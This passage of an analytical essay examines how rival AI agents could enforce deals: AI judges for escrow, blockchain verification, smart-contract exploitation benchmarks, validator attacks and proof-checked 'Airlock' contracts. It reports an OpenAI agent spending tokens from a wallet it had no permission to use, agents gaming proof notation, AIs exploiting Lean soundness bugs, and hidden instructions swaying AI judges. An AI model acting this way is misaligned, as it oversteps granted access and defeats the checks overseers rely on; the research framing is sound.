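Someone has to tell a smart contract whether A has stopped work on a weapon, or whether a report that B paid for is any good, and whoever does so controls the payout. This is called the oracle problem, and it means the parties still need the trusted third party that the code was supposed to replace.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper on keeping large markets of AI agents safe, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest using an AI judge to assess agents' work. The smart contract contains the payment terms and the limits on the task, such as a cap on computing power or a ban on using certain data. The judge receives the finished work and the terms, and returns a pass or a fail that the contract carries out. For high-stakes tasks, the agent first deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously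 or negligently. A footnote adds that the judges would need protection against manipulation, should come from independent bodies and would have to pass strict performance tests. The researchers did not test any judges.

*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (October 2026), which is a different survey from the *SoK* on evaluator bribery, did run such a test. It gave 14 models 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Counting a rating of 3 or more as acceptable work, 48 answers deserved payment and 72 did not. The results for four models from the Chinese company Alibaba show the range:

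| Judge | Bad answers approved, out of 72 | Good answers not approved, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The more capable judges accepted less bad work, but they also rejected more good work. With the error rates of Qwen3.5 9B, the formula from the previous section gives a deposit of about 59 to deter a gain of 20, and an honest party would lose 23 of that deposit on average. This loss is larger than the gain from cheating, so escrow would make sense only for very profitable deals.

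The test is somewhat unfair to the judges, because helpfulness is partly a matter of taste and a contract could define acceptable work much more precisely. Eight of the 14 models were also small enough to run locally, and the best models available in late 2026 might do considerably better. But nobody was trying to fool these judges. In a real dispute, the judge reads work from a party with money at stake, and that party can hide instructions in it. *SoK* cites an experiment in which hidden instructions changed how a shopping agent ranked products, and others in which the wording of a listing or an opening offer swayed agents' decisions. An AI judge also reads text from interested parties, so it probably shares this weakness.

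Adding more judges may not help much. When *SoK* required both Qwen3.5 9B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B to approve an answer, the pair still approved 17 of the 19 bad answers that Qwen had approved alone. Gemma did not vote against any of the 19, and the other two were blocked only because it did not return a usable vote. Adding a third model and requiring a majority raised the number of bad approvals to 34.

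Part of the reason is that some models approve almost anything, but judges can also share blind spots. If *n* equally accurate judges make errors with a correlation of ρ, then in a majority vote they are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are worth 1.75, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. Rival AIs choosing a panel would need models with different training data and different developers, and they would have to measure how often those models make the same mistakes.

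### What AI agents use today

Developers have begun to build this kind of infrastructure for ordinary commerce. Most of it is draft standards for Ethereum, known as ERCs. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how three of the main pieces fit together. ERC-8004 gives an agent a lasting identity and a public record of reviews. The x402 protocol lets software pay for data or computing time as part of an ordinary web request, and ERC-8183 adds escrow.

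*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) builds the escrow around an evaluator of the kind described in the previous section. Only the evaluator can mark a job complete. If it has not done so when the job expires, the client can reclaim the money, so an honest provider goes unpaid if the evaluator stays silent. The client may choose the evaluator, and the evaluator does not have to deposit anything.

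*SoK* ran the published escrow code on a private copy of Ethereum and passed it the verdicts of its AI judges. In all 3,840 settlements the code did what the verdict required, whether or not the verdict was right. Missing verdicts were a problem in practice as well as in theory. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers, in 38 cases because it reached its length limit while still reasoning.

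The escrow did much better on a task that a computer could check. *SoK* tested it on jobs that required the provider to compute a document's hash, with simulated evaluators that were dishonest, careless or absent.

| Who decides | Wrong work paid | Correct work paid |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that only the evaluator can run | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that the provider can also run | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

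The researchers chose these cases to provoke failures, so the counts are not failure rates for real jobs. But they do suggest that two AIs writing a contract should state as many terms as possible in a form that code can check. Either side should be able to trigger the check, so that neither has to wait for a third party that may never answer.

Far fewer agents use these standards than the headline figures suggest. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file that listed a service, or roughly 12,000 agents in all. Many of the others were empty placeholders. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity.

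The reviews are worse. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable fakes working together. After removing those reviewers' ratings, 87 percent of the rated agents on Base had no valid reviews left. A review cost about 5 cents to post on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains, and ERC-8004 puts almost no limit on the score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. The standard's designers warn users not to rely on a plain average of everyone's ratings, but the services meant to identify trustworthy reviewers did not yet exist.

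ERC-8004 has a third part, in which independent parties would check an agent's work by repeating it or verifying a proof. This part would matter most to two AIs that distrust each other, but nobody had put it into operation on the three blockchains when Xiong and colleagues collected their data.

### How an AI could tell that a blockchain is real

An AI that runs on someone else's computer sees only what that computer shows it. Suppose A runs on B's hardware, and B offers to put a payment in escrow if A does some work. B could fake a blockchain, show A a deposit that does not exist, and get the work without paying.

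On Bitcoin, A can partly protect itself by checking how much computation went into the blocks it sees. Computers compete to add each block by trying enormous numbers of inputs until one produces a hash below a set target. A can check that input with a single calculation, and a fake block that passes the check takes as much computation to make as a real one. A only has to know roughly how hard the target should be to meet, which it might remember from its training data.

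B can copy the real blockchain up to the present without doing any of the work behind it, so A must make sure that the work it sees is new. A can pick a random number and ask B to have it recorded on the blockchain. Once A sees the number in a block, followed by 144 more blocks, it knows that someone has done about as much computing since it picked the number as the entire Bitcoin network does in a day. If B controlled 1 percent of the network's computing power, faking those blocks would take it about 100 days.

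Even if A has no clock it can trust, faking the 144 blocks would be expensive for B. B would give up the reward it could have earned by adding real blocks, which is 3.125 bitcoins per block, or 450 in total. If the payment in escrow is much smaller than that, and the deposit appears in the same chain of blocks, A has good reason to believe the deposit was made.

Ethereum, which most smart contracts for agents use, is harder to check in this way. Since 2022, it has relied on signatures from participants who have put down deposits, instead of on computation. A can verify the signatures, but it needs an up-to-date list of who is entitled to sign. Someone who has withdrawn their deposit has nothing to lose by selling their old signing key to B. If A's latest list dates from its training, B might buy enough old keys to sign a convincing false history, and A could get a newer list only through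 B's computer.

The most serious weakness is that B controls both A and A's view of the blockchain. B could edit A so that it believes the deposit is real. B could also save a copy of A before the test, make one real deposit, record everything A sees, and play the recording to a thousand other copies. If B also controls the source of A's random numbers, every copy will pick the same number and find it in the same real block. Each copy will then believe the deposit is its own and do the work, but B will have paid only once. Running A inside a secure chip that B cannot read or alter would make these attacks much harder, but A would then have to trust the company that made the chip.

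## Could the AIs bound by a smart contract break it?

A party to a smart contract could try to escape it by exploiting a flaw in the code, by taking over enough of the computers that run the blockchain, or by getting the people behind the blockchain to change its rules. Thieves have exploited flawed code many times, and Ethereum's community once changed its ledger to undo a theft. Nobody has taken over Ethereum yet, but a deal between very powerful AIs might be worth more than such a takeover would cost.

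### The DAO

In 2016, more than 11,000 people put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, an investment fund that existed only as a smart contract. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any plain-language description of what the code was supposed to do.

Members could leave the fund and take their share. But the program paid out a share before recording the payment, so one member could collect the same share many times. On 17 June, an attacker used this mistake to take 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million and about a third of the fund. The blockchain itself worked as designed and recorded the withdrawals as valid. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed the ether was legally theirs because the code allowed them to take it.

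The program also made the attacker wait several weeks before moving the ether elsewhere. Ethereum's developers used the time to write an update that transferred the ether to a new contract, from which members could reclaim their money. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, 87 percent supported the update, though the voters held only about 5 percent of all ether. Most of the network's operators installed it on 20 July. A minority refused and kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. The attacker still had the stolen coins on that ledger.

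People decided which of the two ledgers was the real one by choosing which software to run and which coins to accept, because the code could not settle the question. Two AIs that rely on a blockchain to make their deal final therefore also rely on those people.

### How well AI agents find flaws

AI agents can now carry out similar thefts, at least in simulation. Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020 into a benchmark called SCONE-bench, which Anthropic published in December 2025. Each agent received a contract's source code, a simulated copy of the blockchain, a million simulated coins and one hour. It succeeded if it finished with at least 0.1 coin more than it started with. Ten models, each given eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of the contracts.

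Models may have read about many of these thefts during training, so the results for later thefts are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts from these later thefts, taking a simulated $3.7 million. Over one year, the share of recent contracts that the best models could exploit rose from 2 to 56 percent. The money they could take doubled every 1.3 months, but that trend is much less reliable because two contracts accounted for 92 percent of the money.

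These contracts were all known to be breakable. To test agents on ordinary contracts, Xiao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 newer ones with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

GPT-5 found flaws in two of the 2,849 contracts, but it spent only about $1.22 per contract checked. If A had a billion dollars locked in a contract, it could reasonably spend millions looking for a way to get the money out.

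Later tests produced very different success rates. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), a project with the investment firm Paradigm, took most of the flaws it tested from competitions in which human auditors search code for mistakes. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) assembled an Incidents dataset of 22 real thefts, all too recent for any tested model to have learned about. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real thefts, used 200 of them to test attacks, and told the agents which kind of flaw to exploit and where it was.

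| Test | Conditions | Best attack score |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, 20 recent thefts | One hour, eight attempts, a million simulated coins | 65% |
| EVMbench, flaws from audits | A clean test blockchain | 71% |
| Incidents, 22 recent thefts | Six hours, no hints | 0% |
| CyberChainBench, 200 past thefts | 30 minutes, with hints | 43.7% |

The EVMbench score is for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3 percent. But OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the benchmark and concluded that at least four of the contract flaws listed as "high severity" could not be exploited in practice.

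It is harder to explain why none of the 110 attempts made a profit when Peng and colleagues ran five agents on all 22 thefts. In a separate test, the best agent identified 13 of the 20 flaws on which it was graded. The agents attempting the thefts had to obtain the tokens they needed, while SCONE-bench gave its agents a large balance at the start. Peng and Zhou also had ties to BlockSec, a security firm whose human auditors compete with AI agents, though they published their data and scripts.

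Hints probably account for much of the higher score in CyberChainBench. Memory of past thefts seems to account for less, because Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 6.1 percentage points lower on thefts from 2025 or later (38.8 percent) than on older ones (44.9 percent).

These scores probably understate what an AI trying to escape its own contract could do. Such an AI would know the contract well, could work on it for months, and might have enough money for an expensive attack. Most of the tested agents lacked these advantages, and the models date from spring 2026 or earlier. However, a carefully written escrow contract might be much harder to break than the contracts in these tests.

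Evidence from real thefts is less clear. Two thefts in April 2026 took almost $600 million, according to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*. The analysis firm TRM Labs thinks the attackers probably used AI to choose targets and design the attacks. Investigators inferred this from the sophistication of the attacks and the sudden rise in thefts, but had no direct proof.

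*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a confirmed case in which an internal OpenAI model needed tokens to try out a trading app on an Ethereum test network. When it could not get free ones, it spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use, without exploiting a flaw in any contract. The tokens were almost worthless, but the incident shows that an agent may not need to break a contract if it can find the keys to someone's wallet.

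### Taking over the network

Even a perfect contract depends on the computers that run it. On Ethereum, participants called validators sign blocks. Their votes count in proportion to their deposits, which they can lose for misconduct.

B might try to keep A's request off the ledger until a deadline passes. If a share *f* of the validators leave the request out of their own blocks but accept everyone else's, A waits on average 12/(1 − *f*) seconds, because a new validator gets a turn every 12 seconds. Even if 90 percent of validators do this, the average wait is only about two minutes. To block A for the whole day that the hash-locked swap allows, B needs allies with more than half of the voting power, who can also reject any block that includes the request.

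Reversing a payment is harder. Ethereum treats a block as final once validators with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it, which usually takes about 13 minutes. A conflicting block would also need two thirds, and any two groups that large overlap by at least a third of the deposits, so the validators in the overlap must have voted for both blocks. Their signatures prove it, and if that many validators are caught together, they lose their entire deposits.

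About 36 million ether were on deposit at the end of 2025. At an assumed price of $2,500 each, that comes to $90 billion.

| Share of deposits | What its holders could do | Value of those deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Over one third | Stop new blocks from becoming final, or reverse a final one if they can also keep the honest validators divided | $30 billion |
| Over one half | Keep a request off the ledger indefinitely | $45 billion |
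| Two thirds | Make any valid version of the ledger final without help | $60 billion |

An outsider would have to add its own deposits to the existing ones, so it would need 18 million ether to hold a third of the total. Under the limits in force in 2025, the network accepted only about 57,600 ether of new deposits a day, so depositing that much would have taken more than ten months.

An attacker could instead bribe existing validators to ignore A's request. This censorship might be fairly cheap to buy, because a validator that ignored the request looks the same as one that never received it, so the network has no automatic penalty for ignoring it. A capable AI might also break into the validators' computers. Many of them run the same few programs, so a flaw in a popular one could expose a large share of the network at once.

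These costs are more than enough to protect ordinary commerce, since no sensible attacker would risk $30 billion to reverse a $1 million payment. But a deal between very powerful AIs could be far larger. The world economy produces more than $110 trillion a year, so an agreement over even 1 percent of it would involve more than $1 trillion a year, over 30 times the deposits of a third of the validators.

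Ethereum might be unable to secure such a deal. About 121 million ether exist, worth around $300 billion at the same price, so A could not deposit enough ether to deter A from taking $1 trillion. A could instead pledge tokens that represent dollars or chips, but those are valuable only as long as someone outside the blockchain honours them.

### Changing the rules

If attackers did take over the validators, the remaining users could agree to ignore the attackers' version of the ledger and continue from an earlier one, much as they did after the DAO theft. An attacker therefore has to consider whether people would accept the result. But victims can't count on rescue. In 2017, a user accidentally disabled a widely used wallet program and froze about $150 million of other people's ether. The owners asked for a change to the rules, but the community declined.

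On some networks, a small group can act much faster. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions and records the results on Ethereum, has an elected Security Council. Under rules adopted in 2023, nine of its twelve members can change the network's software immediately in an emergency. Brooks (2026) reports in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* that the council recovered $30 million linked to a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance less than a week earlier. The same power might let a party to a contract on Arbitrum escape it by persuading or bribing nine members, or stealing their keys.

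Stolen keys are already a major problem. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) puts losses from crypto hacks at $8.74 billion for the year by the end of October, including $6.36 billion that Binance lost in one night. Most of the other losses came from stolen keys and attacks on the systems that move assets between blockchains. The security firm CertiK counted about $3 billion frozen or returned in October, mostly from the Binance theft. Blockchain transactions are therefore less final in practice than in theory, at least when the amount is large and many people agree that a theft took place.

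Two AIs arguing over vague terms might get no such agreement. A could claim, like the DAO attacker, that it had only done what the contract allowed. B's chance of recovering a deposit lost this way would depend on whether people believed B, and A might be more persuasive.

### Can auditing keep pace?

But B can use the same skills to find flaws before it signs. Bloomberg's *Crypto Token's 50% Wipeout Shows Magnitude of AI-Hacking Threat* describes an example from Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the details of payments. Taylor Hornby, a security researcher working with the project, used Claude Opus 4.8 to find a flaw that would have let an attacker create unlimited coins. Human experts had missed it for more than four years, and Hornby found it one day after Anthropic released the model. The developers fixed it and think it's unlikely that anyone exploited it, although Zcash's privacy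 makes this hard to confirm.

The case is also a warning for any long-lasting deal, because years of expert review had not protected the code from a new model. The price of Zcash fell by about half after the announcement. If A had placed the earlier example's deposit of 26.7 in Zcash, the deposit's value would have fallen to about 13, too little to deter A from cheating for a gain of 20.

Repairing a contract after signing is difficult too. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 scored 43.7 percent on attacks but repaired only 23.4 percent of the contracts in the repair test. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a partly successful attack earned partial credit, while a repair counted only if it stopped the attack and kept the contract working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9 percent of the attacks, but nearly all of its repairs also broke the contract for ordinary users.

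Most contracts cannot be repaired. Only 153 of the 541 that Huang and colleagues collected were designed to allow updates. A and B could allow updates to theirs and require both signatures for any change, but if A had found a flaw it wanted to use, it could refuse to sign the repair. If one signature were enough, either side could rewrite the deal.

So most of the defence has to happen before signing, and it is harder when A is better at finding flaws than B. Suppose the draft contains one serious flaw. In the Incidents dataset, the best agent found 65 percent of the flaws and the worst found 30 percent. If A were as good as the best and B as poor as the worst, and their chances were independent, A would find a flaw that B missed with a probability of

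0.65 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455.

A could then say nothing, sign the contract and use the flaw later. With three such flaws, A would have about an 84 percent chance of finding at least one that B missed. If B were as good as A at finding flaws, the chance of this happening with a single flaw would fall to about 23 percent.

Assuming independence is pessimistic because some flaws are easy or hard for all agents. All or nearly all of the agents found six of the 22 flaws, and none found four others. If B found only flaws that A also found, the chance that A found a given flaw and B missed it would be 35 percent when they are unequal and zero when they are equal. Finding a flaw is also not the same as exploiting it, as Peng and colleagues' results show.

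B could hire other auditors to make up the difference, but A could offer them more to keep quiet. B could also offer A a reward for reporting flaws, but A would report a flaw only if the reward was worth more than exploiting it.

Auditing a contract before signing also doesn't protect it against AIs that become more capable later. In the data-centre example, A was growing faster than B, so a contract that neither could break today might be easy for A to break in a year. The parties could let the contract expire every few months and sign a newly audited one, but A could then refuse to renew once it was strong enough to do better by fighting, which is the commitment problem the contract was supposed to solve.

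Formal verification offers B more protection than searching for flaws one at a time. The parties write down exactly what the contract must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the code meets these requirements for every possible input. This is practical for short programs. In 2020, the company Runtime Verification verified the contract that collects deposits from Ethereum's validators. It found several serious problems, some caused by bugs in the software that translated the contract into machine instructions.

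A proof covers only the rules that someone wrote down. A proof that no member could withdraw more than their share would have ruled out the DAO theft, but a contract with a hundred complicated terms gives A many chances to leave a gap. A proof about the code also can't stop a majority of validators from ignoring the code, or a misled AI judge from supplying a false verdict. B would do best to insist on terms simple enough for it to understand completely. A could then find the proof, which is the harder task, and B would only have to check it.

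## Can a proof checker do the enforcing?

Proofs can be required for A's actions as well as for the code of a contract that A signs. A program controls everything the deal protects, and A must submit each action to it with a proof that the action keeps to the terms. The program carries out the action only if the proof is correct. This prevents a breach, whereas a deposit only penalizes one. But it works only for terms that the parties can state exactly, and only as long as A cannot get the program to accept a false proof.

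The program can be far less capable than A, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 work.

### Proof-carrying code

The computer scientist George Necula proposed this division of labour in 1997 as a way to run software from strangers. A digital signature shows who sent a program but not whether it is safe, and no general method can settle most questions about what an arbitrary program will do. In Necula's scheme, called proof-carrying code, the author supplies a proof that the program is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The author is better placed to find the proof because they know why the program works. The recipient's checker only has to confirm that each step follows one of a fixed set of rules.

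Most of the early work proved only that a program stayed within the parts of a computer's memory it had permission to use. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by one of Necula's former doctoral students, suggests that AI agents could one day sell each other proof-carrying code, even if they were competitors with good reason to distrust each other.

A proof about a whole AI agent would be much harder, because nobody knows how to prove what a large language model will do next. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) avoid this problem in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* by asking for a proof about each action instead.

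### One proof for each action

In their design, the parties write a contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must hold at every instant, a goal that triggers payment, and a way to end the deal if the agent never reaches the goal. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the escrow, the passwords and anything else the contract protects. The agent can affect the outside world only through a fixed list of tools, such as one for booking hotels. Each action then goes as follows:

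1. The Airlock reads the current state of affairs and shows the agent the part it is allowed to see.
2. The agent chooses a tool and an input, and writes a proof.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to establish, and checks it.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock performs the action and returns the result. If not, nothing happens and the agent gets an error message. It can then repair the proof or try something else.

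Each tool comes with a model of what it might do. Write C(*s*) if the clauses hold in state *s*, and D(*s*, *s′*) if the model allows state *s′* to occur at some point during an action that starts in *s*. For every state *s* that fits what the agent can see and in which C(*s*) holds, the agent has to prove that

- D(*s*, *s′*) is true for at least one *s′*, and
- C(*s′*) is true for every *s′* with D(*s*, *s′*).

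The second condition covers every way the action could turn out, including any moment partway through. Without the first condition, an agent could request an action for which the model lists no outcomes, and it would be trivially true that every listed outcome was acceptable.

The Airlock writes this statement because an agent that wrote its own could choose one that is easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2026 case study by Paglieri and others in which AI agents exploited changes to the notation in a system for submitting proofs. By changing the notation, an agent can make a statement look unchanged while the computer reads it as something trivial.

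Clauses can also fail while the agent is doing nothing. Suppose an agent may spend 1,000 on cloud computing, its jobs cost 10 a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. The bill keeps rising while the agent thinks, so the Airlock has to monitor it and keep 50 in reserve to pay for the shutdown. If it checks once a minute, it must start the shutdown once the bill passes 940, because the bill could rise by 10 before the next check and by another 50 during the shutdown. The agent's own actions may never use up the reserve.

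Writing a proof takes time too, and the situation may change in the meantime. The agent therefore states how many of the Airlock's checks may occur before the action starts, and its proof has to cover everything that could change by then. The request expires after that number of checks.

### Booking a trip

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the design with a family whose AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent. The contract has three clauses:

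- Spending on the trip, including fees, never exceeds 2,000 euros.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The passport goes to nobody except the consulate.

The ratings come from an AI judge whose model and prompt both sides fix when they sign. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's separate 300-euro fee. The agency's agent is not very honest, and one hotel, the Belvedere, pays the agency a commission.

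| The agent's request | What the Airlock does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere for 260 euros | Refuses | The hotel has no rating |
| Rate the Belvedere, then rate it again | Records a 5, then returns the same 5 | The first rating stands |
| Rate the Aurora, then book it for 900 euros | Records an 8 and makes the booking | All three clauses still hold |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | Refuses | The address is not the consulate's |
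| Collect the fee before the visa arrives | Refuses | The agent has not reached the goal |
| Collect the fee with three nights booked and the visa granted | Releases 300 euros | The agent has proved the goal |

The Airlock only has to detect that the agent has no valid proof, not that the agent wants a commission or that the email is a trick.

After the 900-euro booking, the agent can book a second night at price *q* only by proving that 900 + *q* ≤ 2,000. A simpler system might cap each night at 600 euros. That would keep the total for three nights to at most 1,800, but it would reject a trip costing 900, 500 and 500, which is also within the budget. With proofs, the agent can divide the money in any way that stays within the budget.

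The family cannot withhold the fee once the agent has proved the goal. Unlike under ERC-8183, no evaluator has to approve the payment. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock ends the contract and returns the 300 euros to the family.

### Two guarantees and their assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two guarantees about this design. The first, commitment, is that every clause holds from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever requests or proofs the agent submits. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state where the clauses hold, and only after checking a proof that its own interventions will keep them true. Each proof it accepts after that shows that the next action also keeps them true, so no step can make a clause false.

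The second guarantee, completion, covers how the contract ends. The Airlock pays out only if the agent has reached the goal, and otherwise ends the contract only for a reason the parties agreed on. If there is a deadline, the Airlock must begin the payout or the termination by then. Neither guarantee means that the agent will do the job or that the bank will complete the transfer.

None of this requires the agent to be honest, but it does require a sound checker, one that never accepts a proof of a false statement. The agent must also have no way around the Airlock. If it knew the family's card number, it could pay the Belvedere directly. Before signing, the parties use remote attestation, a signed report from a chip, to confirm that the machine is running the agreed software, though attestation has its own weaknesses.

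The models of the tools must include everything the tools might do. For payments, the Airlock could give each hotel a single-use card with a spending limit, and record the limit before issuing the card. If the limits add up to 1,900 euros but the card company lets the hotels charge 2,050, the family has overspent even though every proof was correct. Accurate models of factories or weapons would be much harder to write.

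The remaining assumption is that the clauses say what the parties mean.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published their definitions and proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean can confirm that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but not that a card company respects its limits. The researchers report no tests of whether AI agents can find the proofs they need in time, or of how much useful work the agents would get done. The commitment guarantee doesn't ensure any useful work, because an Airlock that rejected every request would satisfy it.

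So far the construction covers only one agent under one contract, and the researchers leave agents that share resources to a second paper. This is a serious gap for A and B because both have to respect the split of the data centres. If only A were inside an Airlock, the models would have to cover anything B might do. If B could break a clause alone, A could never prove that the clause would stay true.

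### How it differs from a smart contract

A smart contract controls assets on a blockchain and usually receives data about everything else from an oracle, after the fact. The Airlock controls the tools, so it can stop an action before it happens. In Flashbots' game about harvesting apples, GPT-4 agents broke their contracts and paid the penalty, but an Airlock would have blocked the harvest. If a breach really is impossible, A doesn't need to make a deposit to deter it. The 300 euros in the travel contract are payment for work rather than a deposit.

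The Airlock can also enforce a wider range of terms than a smart contract can. A smart contract must compute whether a condition holds, so someone has to write a program that can always decide the question. The Airlock only checks a proof, so a clause can be any precise statement, even one that no program could decide in every case. The disadvantage is that the agent may fail to find a proof for a safe action.

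The Airlock also runs on a single machine, whereas a smart contract runs on thousands of computers. The machine's host could presumably switch the Airlock off, even if attestation would reveal any change to the software. The two can be combined, with a blockchain handling the payments.

The Airlock does not solve the oracle problem. The travel contract treats the AI judge's rating as the truth, whatever the hotel is like. Keeping the first rating does prevent an agent from asking again until the judge approves. In the test of AI judges described earlier, Qwen3.5 9B approved 26 percent of bad answers. If a judge approved bad hotels at that rate, independently each time, an agent that could ask five times would have a 78 percent chance of getting a bad hotel approved. But a hotel could still write its description to impress the judge, as Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge.

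### Fooling the checker

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, subtitled "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break", relies on the proof checker Lean. In the months before the paper appeared, programmers working with AI found several ways to make Lean accept false proofs. A single flaw of this kind, called a soundness bug, can defeat every clause in a contract, because once a checker accepts a contradiction, anything can be proved from it, including that a hotel with a rating of 5 has a rating of at least 7.

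Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). The bug was not very alarming, because an attacker could use it only by running code in the same process as Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, and anyone who can do that has more direct ways to cheat. It did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

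The next bug affected comparator too. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in the kernel. A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, but Kumar had exploited a different bug in nanoda at the same time. Openwall (2026), a site for security announcements, quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, who expected such exploits to continue: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

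The Lean Language Reference describes another kernel bug that let the same false proof pass both Lean and nanoda, although the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, does not have the bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The security company found the flaw while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The flaw was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel, so the software around a checker needs scrutiny as well.

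Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including the long-established Isabelle.

One defence is to use several checkers and act only if all of them accept. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a false proof would then have to fool every one. If A had a 10 percent chance of fooling each of three checkers, and the chances were independent, the probability of fooling all three would be 0.1 percent. If any proof that fooled one checker also fooled the others, the probability would still be 10 percent. The proofs that got past both Lean and nanoda suggest that assuming independence is too optimistic. Another option is to use a checker that researchers have proved correct. One exists for the proof assistant Rocq, though the proof of its correctness depends on assumptions about the underlying logic.

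A and B could also simplify the checker by accepting only proofs that use basic arithmetic and logic. Kumar's proof relied on an elaborate kind of definition that isn't needed to show that 900 + 500 is less than 2,000. A much smaller program could check the simpler proofs, and it would probably have fewer bugs. But A and B would lose some of their freedom to write any precise clause they liked, which is one of the main advantages of a proof checker over a smart contract.

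Kumar published the false proof, but an AI trying to escape a deal would keep its bug secret and might need to use it only once. The Airlock logs every proof it accepts, so B could recheck them later with better software, but by then the passport might already be in the wrong hands. A deposit would therefore still be useful as a backup, since A would forfeit it if a later check exposed a false proof.

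### Terms that leave something out

A sound checker enforces a badly written contract just as strictly as a good one. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. Their own travel contract has a similar gap, at least in its short form. Its goal is a visa and a booking for each of the three nights, so an agency that obtained the visa would earn its fee even if it booked a hotel in a different city each night.

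Such gaps are hard to avoid. Ciliberto and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2019 paper on incomplete contracts and AI alignment for the point that no contract specifies everything its parties care about. When people disagree about a gap, a court can ask what they would reasonably have wanted. A proof checker can't, and an agent looking for the easiest way to satisfy the clauses is likely to find one that meets their wording but not the intention behind them.

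The researchers suggest using other AI agents to draft the contract's clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that nobody wants. Nobody has shown how well this would work for such contracts. Rivals would each want their own drafting agent, and the side with the better one could propose clauses that looked fair but favoured that side. A better auditor gives A the same kind of advantage with smart contract code.

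Many people could examine and reuse standard clauses for common deals such as payments and bookings. Rival AIs would have no such templates for a promise not to prepare an attack. They could instead agree to terms that the Airlock can check, such as a limit on computing time or a list of systems that A may contact, but A could still prepare an attack within those limits. To enforce the broader promise, the enforcer would need enough intelligence to recognise an attack that nobody had described in advance.

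## How could rival AIs build a third system to enforce their deal?

Neither A nor B would trust an intelligent enforcer that the other had built alone, but they could build one together. In the most complete version of this idea, which dates from online discussions of decision theory in 2009, A and B hand everything they own to the new system and shut themselves down. In weaker versions, both keep running, and the new system only judges whether a promise is sincere or whether either side is breaking the rules.

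### Joint construction

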